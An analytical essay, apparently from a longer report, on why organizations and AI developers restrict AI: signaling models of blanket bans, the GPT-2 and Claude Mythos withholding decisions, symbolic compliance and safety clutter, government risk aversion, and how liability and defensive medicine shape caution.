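Economists have a standard account of when an action can reveal a quality that its audience can't observe directly. The main requirement is that the action be harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality than for those who have it. *The Market for Silver Bullets* applies this line of work, for which George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz won the Nobel Prize in 2001, to the market for security.

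Suppose customers want to deal with companies that use AI responsibly but can't tell which ones do. A competent firm knows where its confidential data is and who handles it, and a careless firm doesn't. Being seen as responsible is worth 10 to either firm. All numbers in this example are invented.

A targeted control, such as an approved tool that blocks confidential data, costs the competent firm 6 and the careless firm 14, because the careless firm first has to find out what data it holds and hire people who can protect it. With a reward of 10, the competent firm gains 4 by adopting the control, while the careless firm would lose 4 and so does not adopt it. Customers who see the control can therefore infer that the firm is competent. This works only because the reward lies between the two costs. If the reward rose to 15, the careless firm would adopt the control too, and customers could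 no longer tell the firms apart.

A blanket ban takes one memo and costs either firm 4.

| | Competent firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of targeted control | 6 | 14 |
| Net gain if customers reward it with 10 | 4 | −4 |
| Cost of blanket ban | 4 | 4 |
| Net gain if customers reward it with 10 | 6 | 6 |

Both firms adopt the ban, so customers learn nothing from it. As long as customers reward the ban and the targeted control equally, even the competent firm, which could use the better control, gains more from the ban (6 instead of 4).

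Making the ban more costly would not help. If it cost each firm 9, both would still adopt it and customers would learn nothing from it. A large sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere firm would have found it harder to make, though people often take the size of the sacrifice alone as proof.

Customers may eventually realize that they can learn little about a firm from its ban. Suppose half of all firms are competent, and customers give a firm with a ban half the reward, 5, and a firm without any control nothing. Competent and careless firms still each gain 1 on balance from a ban, so both keep it if customers can't recognize a targeted control. If customers can recognize one, competent firms do better by switching to it, since they gain 4 instead of 1. Customers can then conclude that a firm with only a ban is careless, so the ban is no longer worth keeping.

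The 4 also includes only the cost the firm itself bears. Suppose the ban costs employees and clients another 11 in lost time and slower service. The total of 15 is more than the reward, so a firm that bore all of it would not ban AI for show. Florêncio and Herley explained universities' strict password rules in much the same way.

The model assumes that a firm knows how good its own security is. *The Market for Silver Bullets* rejects that assumption and argues that sellers of security, like buyers, lack this information. A careless firm may sincerely believe that its ban makes it safe, and so mislead its customers just as much without meaning to.

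### The argument that AI restrictions are displays

Three premises together support the claim that organizations restrict AI for show: outsiders can see how strict a control is but not how well it fits the threat, outsiders reward strictness, and organizations respond to the reward.

Schneier argues in *The Feeling and Reality of Security* that people notice whether security works when they have enough examples and not too much emotion about them. They find out fairly quickly whether a burglar alarm works, because they can follow crime rates. If a country had no terrorist attacks before or after it introduced an antiterrorism system, people can't tell what the system did. Many AI risks are more like terrorism. The public seldom hears of a leak through a chatbot, and there are few or no examples of the worst misuse that developers fear.

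Experts may not be able to judge whether a control fits the risk either. In *Security practices in AI development*, the political scientists Spelda and Stritecky (2025) explain why nobody can guarantee that a language model is safe. Developers train models on human judgments about which answers are better, but those judgments are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and a model may draw the wrong general lesson from them. Testers then try to provoke harmful answers, but can try only a small share of possible requests. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that developers use safety practices partly to manage public unease about a product whose safety they cannot guarantee.

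But a control that can't guarantee safety may still improve it, and Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite evidence that filtering a model's inputs and outputs makes its safeguards harder to get around. Outsiders also differ in how much they can find out. A large customer can ask a supplier how it handles data, and a government institute can spend weeks attacking a model to test it, so the premise is most convincing for the general public.

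The evidence that audiences reward strictness is mixed. Politicians often reward it. In 2018, when the press learned that a TSA working group was studying an end to screening at small airports, Senator Charles Schumer condemned the idea before the agency had proposed anything. Passengers, however, were delighted when they were allowed to keep their shoes on. For AI, the best evidence is BlackBerry's survey, in which many respondents gave corporate reputation as a reason for bans. This suggests that managers expect a scandal to hurt them, but not that customers trust a company more for banning ChatGPT.

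The last premise fits the evidence least well. If bans had few drawbacks and large rewards, most employers would have one, but outright bans are uncommon. Many workplace rules are also internal documents that customers never see, so they can't impress the public, though some may be meant for auditors. If organizations restrict AI for show, they would likely announce their bans prominently, spend little on enforcing them, and perhaps loosen them without an announcement. Researchers could check this by comparing press releases with spending on enforcement. Without such evidence, display is a plausible motive for some bans but a poor explanation for how employers behave in general.

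Developers who withhold a model are a better place to look for display, because they announce the decision to the whole world.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fake news so convincingly that the company decided not to release it. The press summed up the decision as "too dangerous to release". Some researchers considered it a wise precaution and others dismissed it, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

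OpenAI released the model in stages, which it said would give people time to study the risks and prepare for them. It published a small version immediately, larger ones during the spring and summer, and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI tied its restriction on GPT-2 to a specific harm and removed it when evidence of that harm failed to appear, and both facts count against calling it theater. But nine months without visible misuse can't show that the delay prevented anything, because the misuse might not have happened even without the delay. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, since it was not selling GPT-2, and the announcement brought it a lot of attention. A developer that cared only about publicity could have done the same, so outsiders could not learn much about OpenAI's motives from the decision alone.

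### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Seven years later, Anthropic made a similar announcement about a far more capable model. On April 7, 2026, it introduced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to members of a program called Project Glasswing. The program had about 50 members, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026).

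Anthropic said that Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the industry needed time to prepare. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. It built 181 working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous flagship had built two. An attacker with such a model could exploit a flaw before the software's maker knew of it, and giving makers a head start addresses that threat directly. The developer Simon Willison found this persuasive, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) he called the restriction necessary.

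Critics replied that calling a product "too dangerous to release" is a very effective way to advertise it. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the release "very much a PR play" and said it had worked, because many reporters repeated the company's claims uncritically. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling to the public. Some of its partners were paying customers, however, and Anthropic set a price for them of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. It also offered $100 million in usage credits, according to Carvão (2026) in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*.

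A more damaging objection to withholding Mythos is that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published discoveries with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. If public models could already do the same work, withholding Mythos would protect very little. But Schneier points out that finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack, and accepts that Mythos was better at attacks. A reader commenting on the post adds that, as they understood it, Aisle had told the small models where to look, and locating a flaw is much of the work.

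Schneier and Lie complained instead that outsiders had seen only the successes. Anthropic reported that its contractors checked 198 of Mythos's findings and agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. But it did not disclose how often Mythos raised false alarms, and similar models had reported flaws in code that had already been repaired. If a model reported a few hundred real flaws among many thousands of false ones, experts would still have to sort through them, which would make the model less useful to an unskilled attacker.

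Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account of what the model could do, and it is stronger than the evidence about GPT-2 ever became. Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* lists a report on using Mythos to secure Firefox. The report's title refers to more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. According to it-daily's *Too Dangerous to Release?*, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tested the model and warned that it could combine apparently harmless flaws into severe attacks. Both Cloudflare and the Firefox project had access through Anthropic, but Cloudflare sells protection for websites and would gain little by exaggerating a rival company's product.

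Mythos was therefore both a real advance and a publicity success, and the critics are wrong if they mean that the publicity rules out the advance. Still, withholding a model is a poor way to prove that it is powerful, because a developer loses fewer sales by withholding a weaker model. OpenAI soon announced that it would not release GPT-5.4-Cyber to the general public either. The tests by Mozilla's engineers and Cloudflare are much better evidence of Mythos's power than Anthropic's decision to restrict it.

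The decision is somewhat more informative as a sign of responsibility. A developer that cares about the damage its model might do loses less by withholding the model than one that doesn't, because it counts the avoided damage as a gain. Schneier and Lie, who are otherwise critical, treat the decision as evidence of seriousness. But free publicity and revenue from partners reduced what the developer gave up, so a less scrupulous company could more easily imitate the decision.

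The restriction also addressed some parts of the threat better than others. It gave the largest software makers a head start but left out many people who protect medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks. Mythos was probably less able to find flaws in such software unaided, because its training data included less of it. An attacker who knew the field could make up for that, but these defenders had no access to the model. Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to admit more academic researchers and specialists, which would also have increased the risk that someone leaked access. Anthropic did loosen its restrictions once it had another control, and by June it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters on its riskiest uses.

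Schneier and Lie also called for independent audits and for rules requiring developers to publish overall performance figures, including false alarms. In the example of the two firms, the ban stops being an advantage once customers can recognize a better control. Published error rates would have the same effect among AI developers, because outsiders could judge a company by more than how much it has restricted.

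## Compliance aimed at auditors and courts

Most workplace rules on AI never reach the public, but auditors, regulators and judges can ask to see them. They usually review the work after it is done, so they ask for a written policy, committee minutes, or a record of who approved the tool. Symbolic compliance means having policies and offices that show attention to a law or norm, whether or not they change how the work is done. An examiner who reads only the paperwork can't tell which ones do.

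### Rules adopted for legitimacy

The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that many of the formal departments and procedures in modern organizations spread because people have come to expect them of any properly run organization, rather than because complicated work needs coordination. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, even if they don't improve its work.

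Such structures can interfere with the work, so organizations keep the two separate, which sociologists call decoupling. A company's AI committee might meet every month while its engineers keep using whatever tools they like. Close inspection would expose this, so people rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

If AI rules followed this pattern, organizations would be strict on paper and lax in practice. That could explain a ban that nobody enforces, but not why a company would actually cut its staff off from a useful tool.

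### How judges came to trust company procedures

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but was vague about compliance, which left employers to decide what they had to do. In *Working Law* (2016), the subject of the review essay *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how personnel specialists and lawyers inside firms proposed grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations, which other firms copied. Once most large employers had such procedures, judges began to treat them as signs of good faith. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law regulates end up shaping what the law means.

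The evidence comes from a representative sample of federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from the first 35 years after the act. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these procedures became symbols of compliance first inside organizations and later in judges' reasoning. For *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman identified opinions in which a judge inferred from the existence of a procedure that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining the procedure. Their logistic regression showed that employers were much more likely to win when judges reasoned this way.

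The evidence has three weaknesses. A judge who already thinks the employer should win may cite the procedure as an extra reason, in which case that reasoning didn't cause the result. Court opinions also leave out the many disputes that employers settle. Because both articles draw on the same data, the second does not independently confirm the first.

AI rules often leave a similar gap for specialists to fill. A US government memorandum by Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, directs agencies to write policies on generative AI with "adequate safeguards" that avoid "undue risk", but leaves them to interpret both phrases. If courts come to accept a ban as proof of care, employers will have a reason to ban AI that is unrelated to leaks. But Edelman's cases concern grievance procedures and similar structures, which add paperwork and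 take little away from anyone. No comparable body of AI rulings exists yet, so extending the argument from those procedures to AI bans is an inference.

### Managing the risk to one's own reputation

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offers a better explanation of why an organization might enforce an ill-fitting rule. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power described how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can rarely judge how well a surgeon operates or a lecturer teaches, so they check the system for supervising that work. Organizations respond by arranging their work so that it leaves evidence auditors can check.

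*The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) extended the argument from audit to risk. A hospital faces the primary risk that a patient comes to harm and a secondary risk that the harm will damage the hospital's reputation. Power argues in *Risky business* that an organization worried about its reputation has to try to manage everything, because almost anything can damage a reputation. According to *Organized Uncertainty* (Power, 2008), risk management also creates a demand for proof that managers acted, and lacking that proof becomes a new risk to reputation that they have to manage. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) uses English universities as its illustration.

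A total ban on AI suits an organization whose compliance is aimed at auditors and courts. The ban produces only one memo and a list of blocked websites, while an approved tool with a data filter produces a continuing record, including entries that will show the filter failing. If a leak happens despite the ban, the employer can say that the employee broke the rules.

Power's account interprets a broad trend, and it is hard to refute because a manager could adopt almost any control for the sake of reputation. The risk of harm and the risk to reputation also often call for the same action, since the surest way for a hospital to avoid a scandal over leaked records is to stop the leaks. They call for different actions when outsiders would never learn of the harm, or would blame the hospital for something harmless.

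### Two gaps between rules and results

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell argue that researchers have paid too much attention to the gap between an organization's policy and its practice. There can also be a gap between the practice and its purpose, when people follow a policy faithfully but it doesn't achieve its goal. In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (2014), Haack and Schoeneborn call the first gap policy–practice decoupling and the second means–ends decoupling.

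Three imaginary hospitals that all want to stop patient records from leaking show how the gaps differ.

| What the hospital does | Does practice match policy? | Does practice serve the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans AI in its handbook and never enforces the ban | No | No |
| Forbids AI sites on its network and blocks them all, while staff paste records into chatbots on their phones | Yes | No |
| Approves one tool that blocks patient data, and spot checks find few leaks | Yes | Mostly |

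An auditor who compares policy with practice will catch the first hospital and pass the second. An organization that enforces a maximal restriction usually resembles the second hospital, because it chose the rule for its strictness without checking whether it would stop the harm. Enforcing the rule well doesn't correct that mistake. Some bans have both gaps. If the second hospital had also banned AI on phones, its staff would have been both breaking the rule and leaking records. Nobody seems to have counted how many real AI bans have which gap.

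Measures that improve compliance with a rule can make the rule less effective at achieving its purpose. Frank Wijen argued this about sustainability standards, such as rules for farms and forests, in the article Haack and Schoeneborn were commenting on. When outsiders can't easily see what producers do or what effect it has, he wrote, standard-setters adopt uniform, concrete rules and attach strong incentives to them. Compliance improves, but the rules suit varied local conditions badly and leave producers little room to adapt. Pressure to make compliance visible could likewise turn a loosely enforced AI policy into a strictly enforced ban, because a ban is much easier to verify than a rule that depends on the kind of data.

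*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outside reviewers check whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. Such reviews would help hold developers to their policies, but a developer could pass one with a framework that doesn't cover the most dangerous uses or that blocks many harmless ones.

### Safety rules that pile up

Industrial safety has a longer record of rules that people follow to little effect. Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. They say clutter arises when organizations duplicate an activity, specify it in more detail than the job needs, or extend it to places where the hazard is absent. The last of these, which they call generalization, is the closest to maximal restriction.

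Safety clutter builds up because adding a rule is easier than removing one. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* reports that managers in every organization studied could add a safety activity without producing evidence for it. The researchers also warn that attempts to simplify tend to produce more generalization. A single rule against all AI is simpler than a table of tools and data types, but it is also more general.

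AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports newer research that found the same pattern in construction. After serious accidents, companies often imposed blanket requirements that went far beyond the circumstances of the accident and applied even to workers who did not face that risk. Other rules stayed in place out of habit. One safety coordinator described a generic policy that "does not match what we actually do now".

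A rule that prevents no accidents may still be useful to the company. The critical blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists Rae and Provan's four kinds of safety work. Two of these are "demonstrated safety", which means proving to outsiders that the company is safe, and "physical safety", which means changing the workplace. A company that removes a form that contributes only to demonstrated safety could lose a contract, even if no worker would be any less safe.

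This research offers stronger evidence that rules accumulate than that they fail to prevent accidents. Serious accidents are rare at any one site, so a company could drop a useful rule and notice no difference for years. Workers may also dismiss a rule as clutter because it slows them down. AI bans have not proved as durable as construction paperwork. ISACA's polls suggest they have become rarer, perhaps because employees wanted the tools.

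### What studies of AI policies have found

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) documents symbolic compliance in AI projects. The researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed teams whose employer had a responsible-AI group, training materials and assessment templates. One team filled in the templates after the fact, only to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use them only if she had to. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none. The governance staff had actively coached the teams, so a lack of effort by the staff doesn't explain the result.

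This is the gap that Meyer and Rowan described, and it left AI systems with too little scrutiny. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, similarly reports that practitioners struggle to keep documentation up to date as models change, often don't know who is responsible for it, and fear that it will become a compliance exercise.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that UK companies also write little of substance about AI in their annual reports. They may mention AI risk mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. But they may also lack the expertise to say more, or fear that specific statements would expose them to lawsuits, and an annual report may be the wrong place for detail. The reports alone don't show which explanation is right.

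Certification has a related limitation. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, depends on governance controls such as written policies and internal responsibilities, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026). A certificate is therefore better evidence of how a company organizes its decisions than of whether those decisions are good. But the taxonomy, which draws on experience of auditing AI, also attributes most real incidents to missing procedures. Systems discriminate, according to the taxonomy, because no process required anyone to test them for fairness before release. Auditors have an interest in that conclusion, but it is a useful warning against treating all paperwork as empty.

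Two recent papers predict that symbolic compliance will grow. In the mathematical model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), companies settle on visible signs of responsibility when these cost less than reducing harm and regulators can enforce only what they can verify. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that more regulatory pressure produces more committees and reports without a matching increase in control. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper tests its prediction against data on what companies do.

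None of this evidence concerns bans. There are fewer studies of rules that restrict people, and their results are mixed. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) applied the written policies of Australian universities to a fixed set of cases of student AI use, giving 300 combinations of policy and case. The policies clearly prohibited the use in 40.0% of combinations, made it a potential breach in 32.3%, permitted it with conditions in 9.0% and left the answer unclear in the rest. They never clearly permitted it. They were clearer about AI-written text that stays in the finished work than about help that leaves no text behind.

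That last result is consistent with rules written for an examiner, because retained text can serve as evidence in a misconduct hearing, but also with a university simply wanting students to write their own essays. The study used a strict threshold for "clearly permitted" and did not look at enforcement, and many of the universities encourage students to learn with AI. It shows that the written rules lean toward restriction, but not why they do.

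Software companies' rules seem to match the threat more closely. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025) found that the participating companies consistently restricted what data staff could share with chatbots. Their other rules depended on whether they used a chatbot without a license, had an enterprise license, or ran an open model on their own machines. Each arrangement sends data to a different place, so a company concerned about leaks should treat them differently. Software firms may be unusually good at this because they understand the tools and would lose a great deal by forbidding them.

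### Risk aversion in government

Government agencies answer to auditors, courts and legislatures, and some official guidance now describes their caution as an obstacle. OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* lists risk aversion among the barriers found across government. Agencies overcorrect after publicized failures, such as a chatbot that gave out false information, and often seem to treat most AI projects as high-risk. The clearest example of caution aimed at an outside examiner is in procurement, where many officials are unsure whether they may use AI to help award contracts and avoid it for fear that losing bidders will challenge the decision.

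The OECD supports its broader claim with a count by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that only 2% of the initiatives in a database of national AI policies adjusted their requirements to the level of risk. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a national strategy or funding program may contain no requirements to adjust. The OECD also notes some evidence that the caution is easing.

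In the United States, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) applies the term "risk-averse" to the previous administration. This is a political judgment about a rival, so it is weak evidence of how agencies behave. In the more measured memorandum that the fact sheet announces, Vought tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to keep their precautions in proportion to the expected risk. Agencies must still test an AI system and assess its impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. If such a system doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver.

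The memorandum also required agencies to publish compliance plans, and FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) compared about 20 of them. The obstacles agencies cited most were poor data, old computer systems, and a lack of skills and money. The Department of Energy complained that staff could not use the latest AI tools because the services were still waiting for security authorization, in almost the same words as a year earlier. Agencies are unlikely to admit to excessive caution, so its absence from the plans is weak evidence that it didn't occur, but the reused text suggests that some agencies treated the plan as a formality.

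No agency said that it had approved a waiver, but few needed one yet in the autumn of 2025, because they had until April 2026 to document the required precautions. The lack of reported waivers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that officials were reluctant to grant them, even though an official who grants one must justify it in writing and can't delegate the responsibility.

Officials can also remove controls without checking what they prevent. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said the department now treats barriers in testing, data sharing and security authorization as operational risks. Some of those barriers may well be unnecessary, but a general campaign against delay treats a test that rightly holds back a weak system the same way as a pointless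 form.

### When formal structures change results

Research on diversity programs gives some idea of when formal structures work. In *Best practices or best guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly used federal workforce data from 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to compare three approaches: making somebody responsible for diversity, reducing managers' bias through training and feedback, and connecting women and minority workers with mentors and networks.

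Structures that assigned responsibility, such as affirmative action plans, diversity committees and dedicated staff, led to the broadest increases in management diversity. Mentoring and networking had modest effects, and training and feedback had the least. Training worked better at employers that had also made somebody responsible. The Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) draws the lesson that organizations should hold themselves responsible for setting and meeting goals. Employers chose their own programs, so those that appointed a diversity manager may have been more committed from the start. Still, committees and plans are the kind of structure that the judges Edelman studied accepted too easily, and here they coincided with real increases in diversity.

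The effective programs differed from the others in making someone responsible for a result that others could measure. Training can satisfy an examiner once every manager has attended, but a goal for increasing the share of women in management can't be met until that share rises.

*Gender Shades*, a published audit of commercial face-analysis software, had a similar effect. It named companies whose products made many more errors on darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini tested the same products a year later, the named companies had cut those errors substantially, but a company not named in the first audit had not, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The comparison is only suggestive because it covers so few companies. But the auditors had measured the harm itself, so a company could improve its score only by making fewer errors.

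Some employers have started counting good documentation of model tests toward employees' performance targets, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* cites studies in which this kept employees working on the documentation. This rewards the document, however, and the diversity research suggests that rewarding the outcome would be better. A manager who runs a hospital's AI policy could report both the leaks the policy missed and the harmless tasks it blocked. A total ban would then do badly on the second measure even if it did well on the first.

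A change to the UK Corporate Governance Code may show how examiners handle the difference between a ban that employees obey and one that prevents harm. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, boards should declare whether their most important internal controls have worked effectively. *The AI Risk Observatory* suggests that this could push companies to write more concretely about AI. Much will depend on which kind of ban boards and auditors consider "effective".

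## What liability does to the level of caution

An organization may also restrict AI because it fears that a court will make it pay for harm the AI causes. Under negligence law, which covers most accidents, an organization has to pay only if it took less than reasonable care. Economists study this rule as an incentive, because a firm that expects to pay for careless accidents will spend money to prevent them. It may still spend too much or too little, depending on what courts count as reasonable and who pays for the precautions.

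Most of the evidence comes from medicine and applies to AI only by analogy, though several recent experiments tested how people judge doctors who use AI.

### The right amount of care

Suppose a firm runs an AI system that could cause an accident with a harm of 100. The firm can spend 0, 10, 20 or 30 on care, and each extra 10 prevents fewer accidents than the one before. All the numbers are invented.

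| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 14 | 34 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 12 | 42 |

The total cost to everybody is lowest at 10. Going from 10 to 20 would prevent a few more accidents, but it would cost another 10 and save only 6.

If courts require the firm to spend exactly 10 on care and everybody knows it, the firm will spend 10. Spending nothing would leave it with expected damages of 40, and spending more than 10 would gain it nothing, because 10 already makes it safe from lawsuits. The firm takes the right amount of care even if it is interested only in its own money.

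### When nobody knows the standard

"Reasonable" is vague, and courts have ruled on few AI accidents. Calfee and Craswell worked out what a profit-maximizing firm does when it can't predict the standard in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

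Suppose the firm in the example faces either a demanding court or a haphazard one. The demanding court usually blames a firm that spent 10 on care but rarely one that spent 20. The haphazard court lets many careless firms off and blames some careful ones. The firm's cost is its spending on care plus the damages it can expect to pay.

| Spending on care | Demanding court: chance of liability after an accident | Firm's cost | Haphazard court: chance of liability after an accident | Firm's cost |
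|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 0.40 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 24 | 0.35 | 17 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 21.4 | 0.30 | 24.2 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.25 | 33 |

With the demanding court, the firm spends 20, which is too much because the step from 10 to 20 prevents only 6 of harm. The firm takes that step anyway because it cuts expected damages by 12.6, mostly by making the court much less likely to blame the firm. With the haphazard court, the firm spends nothing, which is too little. Spending 10 would prevent 20 of harm but cut the firm's expected damages by only 9. Uncertainty about the law can therefore make a firm too cautious or too careless.

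Calfee and Craswell's general result combines these two effects. They write x for how risky the firm's behavior is, L(x) for the expected harm, F(x) for the chance of liability, and x* for the level of risk that is best for everybody. At x*, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The part before the minus sign is the added harm that the firm expects not to pay for. The part after it reflects the added chance of having to pay for all the harm. If the expression is negative, the firm takes too much care, and if it is positive, too little.

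Calfee and Craswell show that firms will often take too much care even when courts are equally likely to set the standard too high or too low. A firm that dislikes risk will take even more care. Too little care is most likely when the best policy is to reduce the risk of an accident almost to zero. These results assume that a firm found at fault pays for the whole accident. If it paid only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, uncertainty would always lead to too little care.

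### Losses that nobody can sue over

Even with the demanding court, the firm doesn't choose the strictest option, because spending 30 costs it more than it saves in damages. But if the firm bears only a tenth of the cost of care and other people bear the rest, the strictest option becomes its cheapest with either court. An organization that bans AI is often in a similar position, since employees lose the time AI would have saved them and customers or patients lose the benefit.

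People harmed because an AI tool was forbidden can seldom sue. A patient injured by a tool may find out and hire a lawyer, but a patient whose tumor a forbidden tool would have spotted will probably never know. Suppose a tool would prevent ten injuries a year in a hospital and cause two, and each injury does 100 in harm. If the hospital has to pay for half of the injuries the tool causes, adopting it adds 100 to expected damages. If the hospital would have had to pay for one in twenty of the injuries the tool prevents, adopting it saves only 50. A hospital that considered only damages would therefore reject the tool, even though it would spare patients a net eight injuries a year.

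For now, a hospital that waits to adopt AI takes less legal risk than one that goes first, but this difference can shrink as a technology becomes normal. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although most tugs at the time had none. A court could one day treat a hospital without AI in the same way.

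### What lawsuits do to doctors

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order tests or avoid patients mainly to reduce their risk of being sued. In May 2003 Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania physicians in six specialties with a high risk of malpractice claims. Of the 824 who responded, 93% reported practicing defensive medicine, according to Newswise. Most described extra tests and referrals, but 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complicated problems. Restricting a practice in this way resembles banning AI, because both withhold a service.

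The survey shows how many doctors act defensively at least sometimes, but not how much doing so changes their work. It also took place during an insurance crisis, when many doctors wanted limits on lawsuits and so had reason to describe the effects of lawsuits as serious. To measure the effect of liability, researchers have to compare similar patients whose doctors face different legal threats.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied nearly all elderly Medicare patients hospitalized with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, comparing trends in states that had limited malpractice liability with those in states that had not. Direct limits, such as caps on damages, cut hospital spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, estimates that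 the extra care given without these limits cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. States choose whether to pass such laws, so something else about those states could explain part of the difference.

Frakes and Gruber found a cleaner comparison in the US military. Active-duty patients can't sue over care from military doctors on a base, but they can sue over care at a civilian hospital. Their families can sue in both places. Frakes and Gruber compared on-base with off-base care for active-duty patients, and made the same comparison for other patients to remove general differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also used base hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

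In military health data covering nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse health, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). RevCycleIntelligence adds that the effect was stronger in states without caps on damages, which is what we would expect if fear of lawsuits was the cause. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, still call their evidence "suggestive". The results may not apply to civilian care, because military doctors are more likely to earn a salary than to be paid per test, and soldiers are healthier than most patients.

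Fear of lawsuits doesn't always lead to more treatment. Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, applied the same method to childbirth and found that immunity from lawsuits increased cesarean sections, with no measurable harm to patients. The increase was about 4% in data on 1,016,606 births, according to MIT News' *Moving beyond “defensive medicine”*. Gruber suggests that liability's restraining effect may be a good thing, because doctors earn more from cesareans and may otherwise perform too many. Frakes (2012), in an earlier article with the same title, had found no evidence that malpractice pressure substantially increased cesareans, although caps on damages were associated with fewer episiotomies, a surgical cut made during some births.

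Defensive medicine costs less than the survey might lead readers to expect. Mello and colleagues estimated that it cost the United States $45.6 billion in 2008, out of $55.6 billion for the whole malpractice system (Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent* (2010)). The $45.6 billion was about 2% of health spending. McKnight's quotes their warning that the defensive medicine figure rests on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations". So the threat of lawsuits changes total care by only a few percent, even though nearly all doctors in high-risk specialties may act defensively.

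Malpractice courts look more haphazard than demanding. Kessler cites research in which only one in 15 patients with a negligent injury received compensation, while five-sixths of compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. In the example, a firm facing a court like that spent nothing on care. Doctors order extra tests anyway, which Kessler attributes to health insurance paying for most of them. Their position is like that of a firm that bears only a tenth of the cost of care.

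Extra care may also protect the doctor. A clinical review also called *Defensive Medicine* cites a study in which higher-spending hospital doctors faced a 0.3% risk of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for lower-spending ones. The higher-spending doctors may have made fewer mistakes, in which case some of the spending wasn't wasted.

### Following or rejecting AI advice

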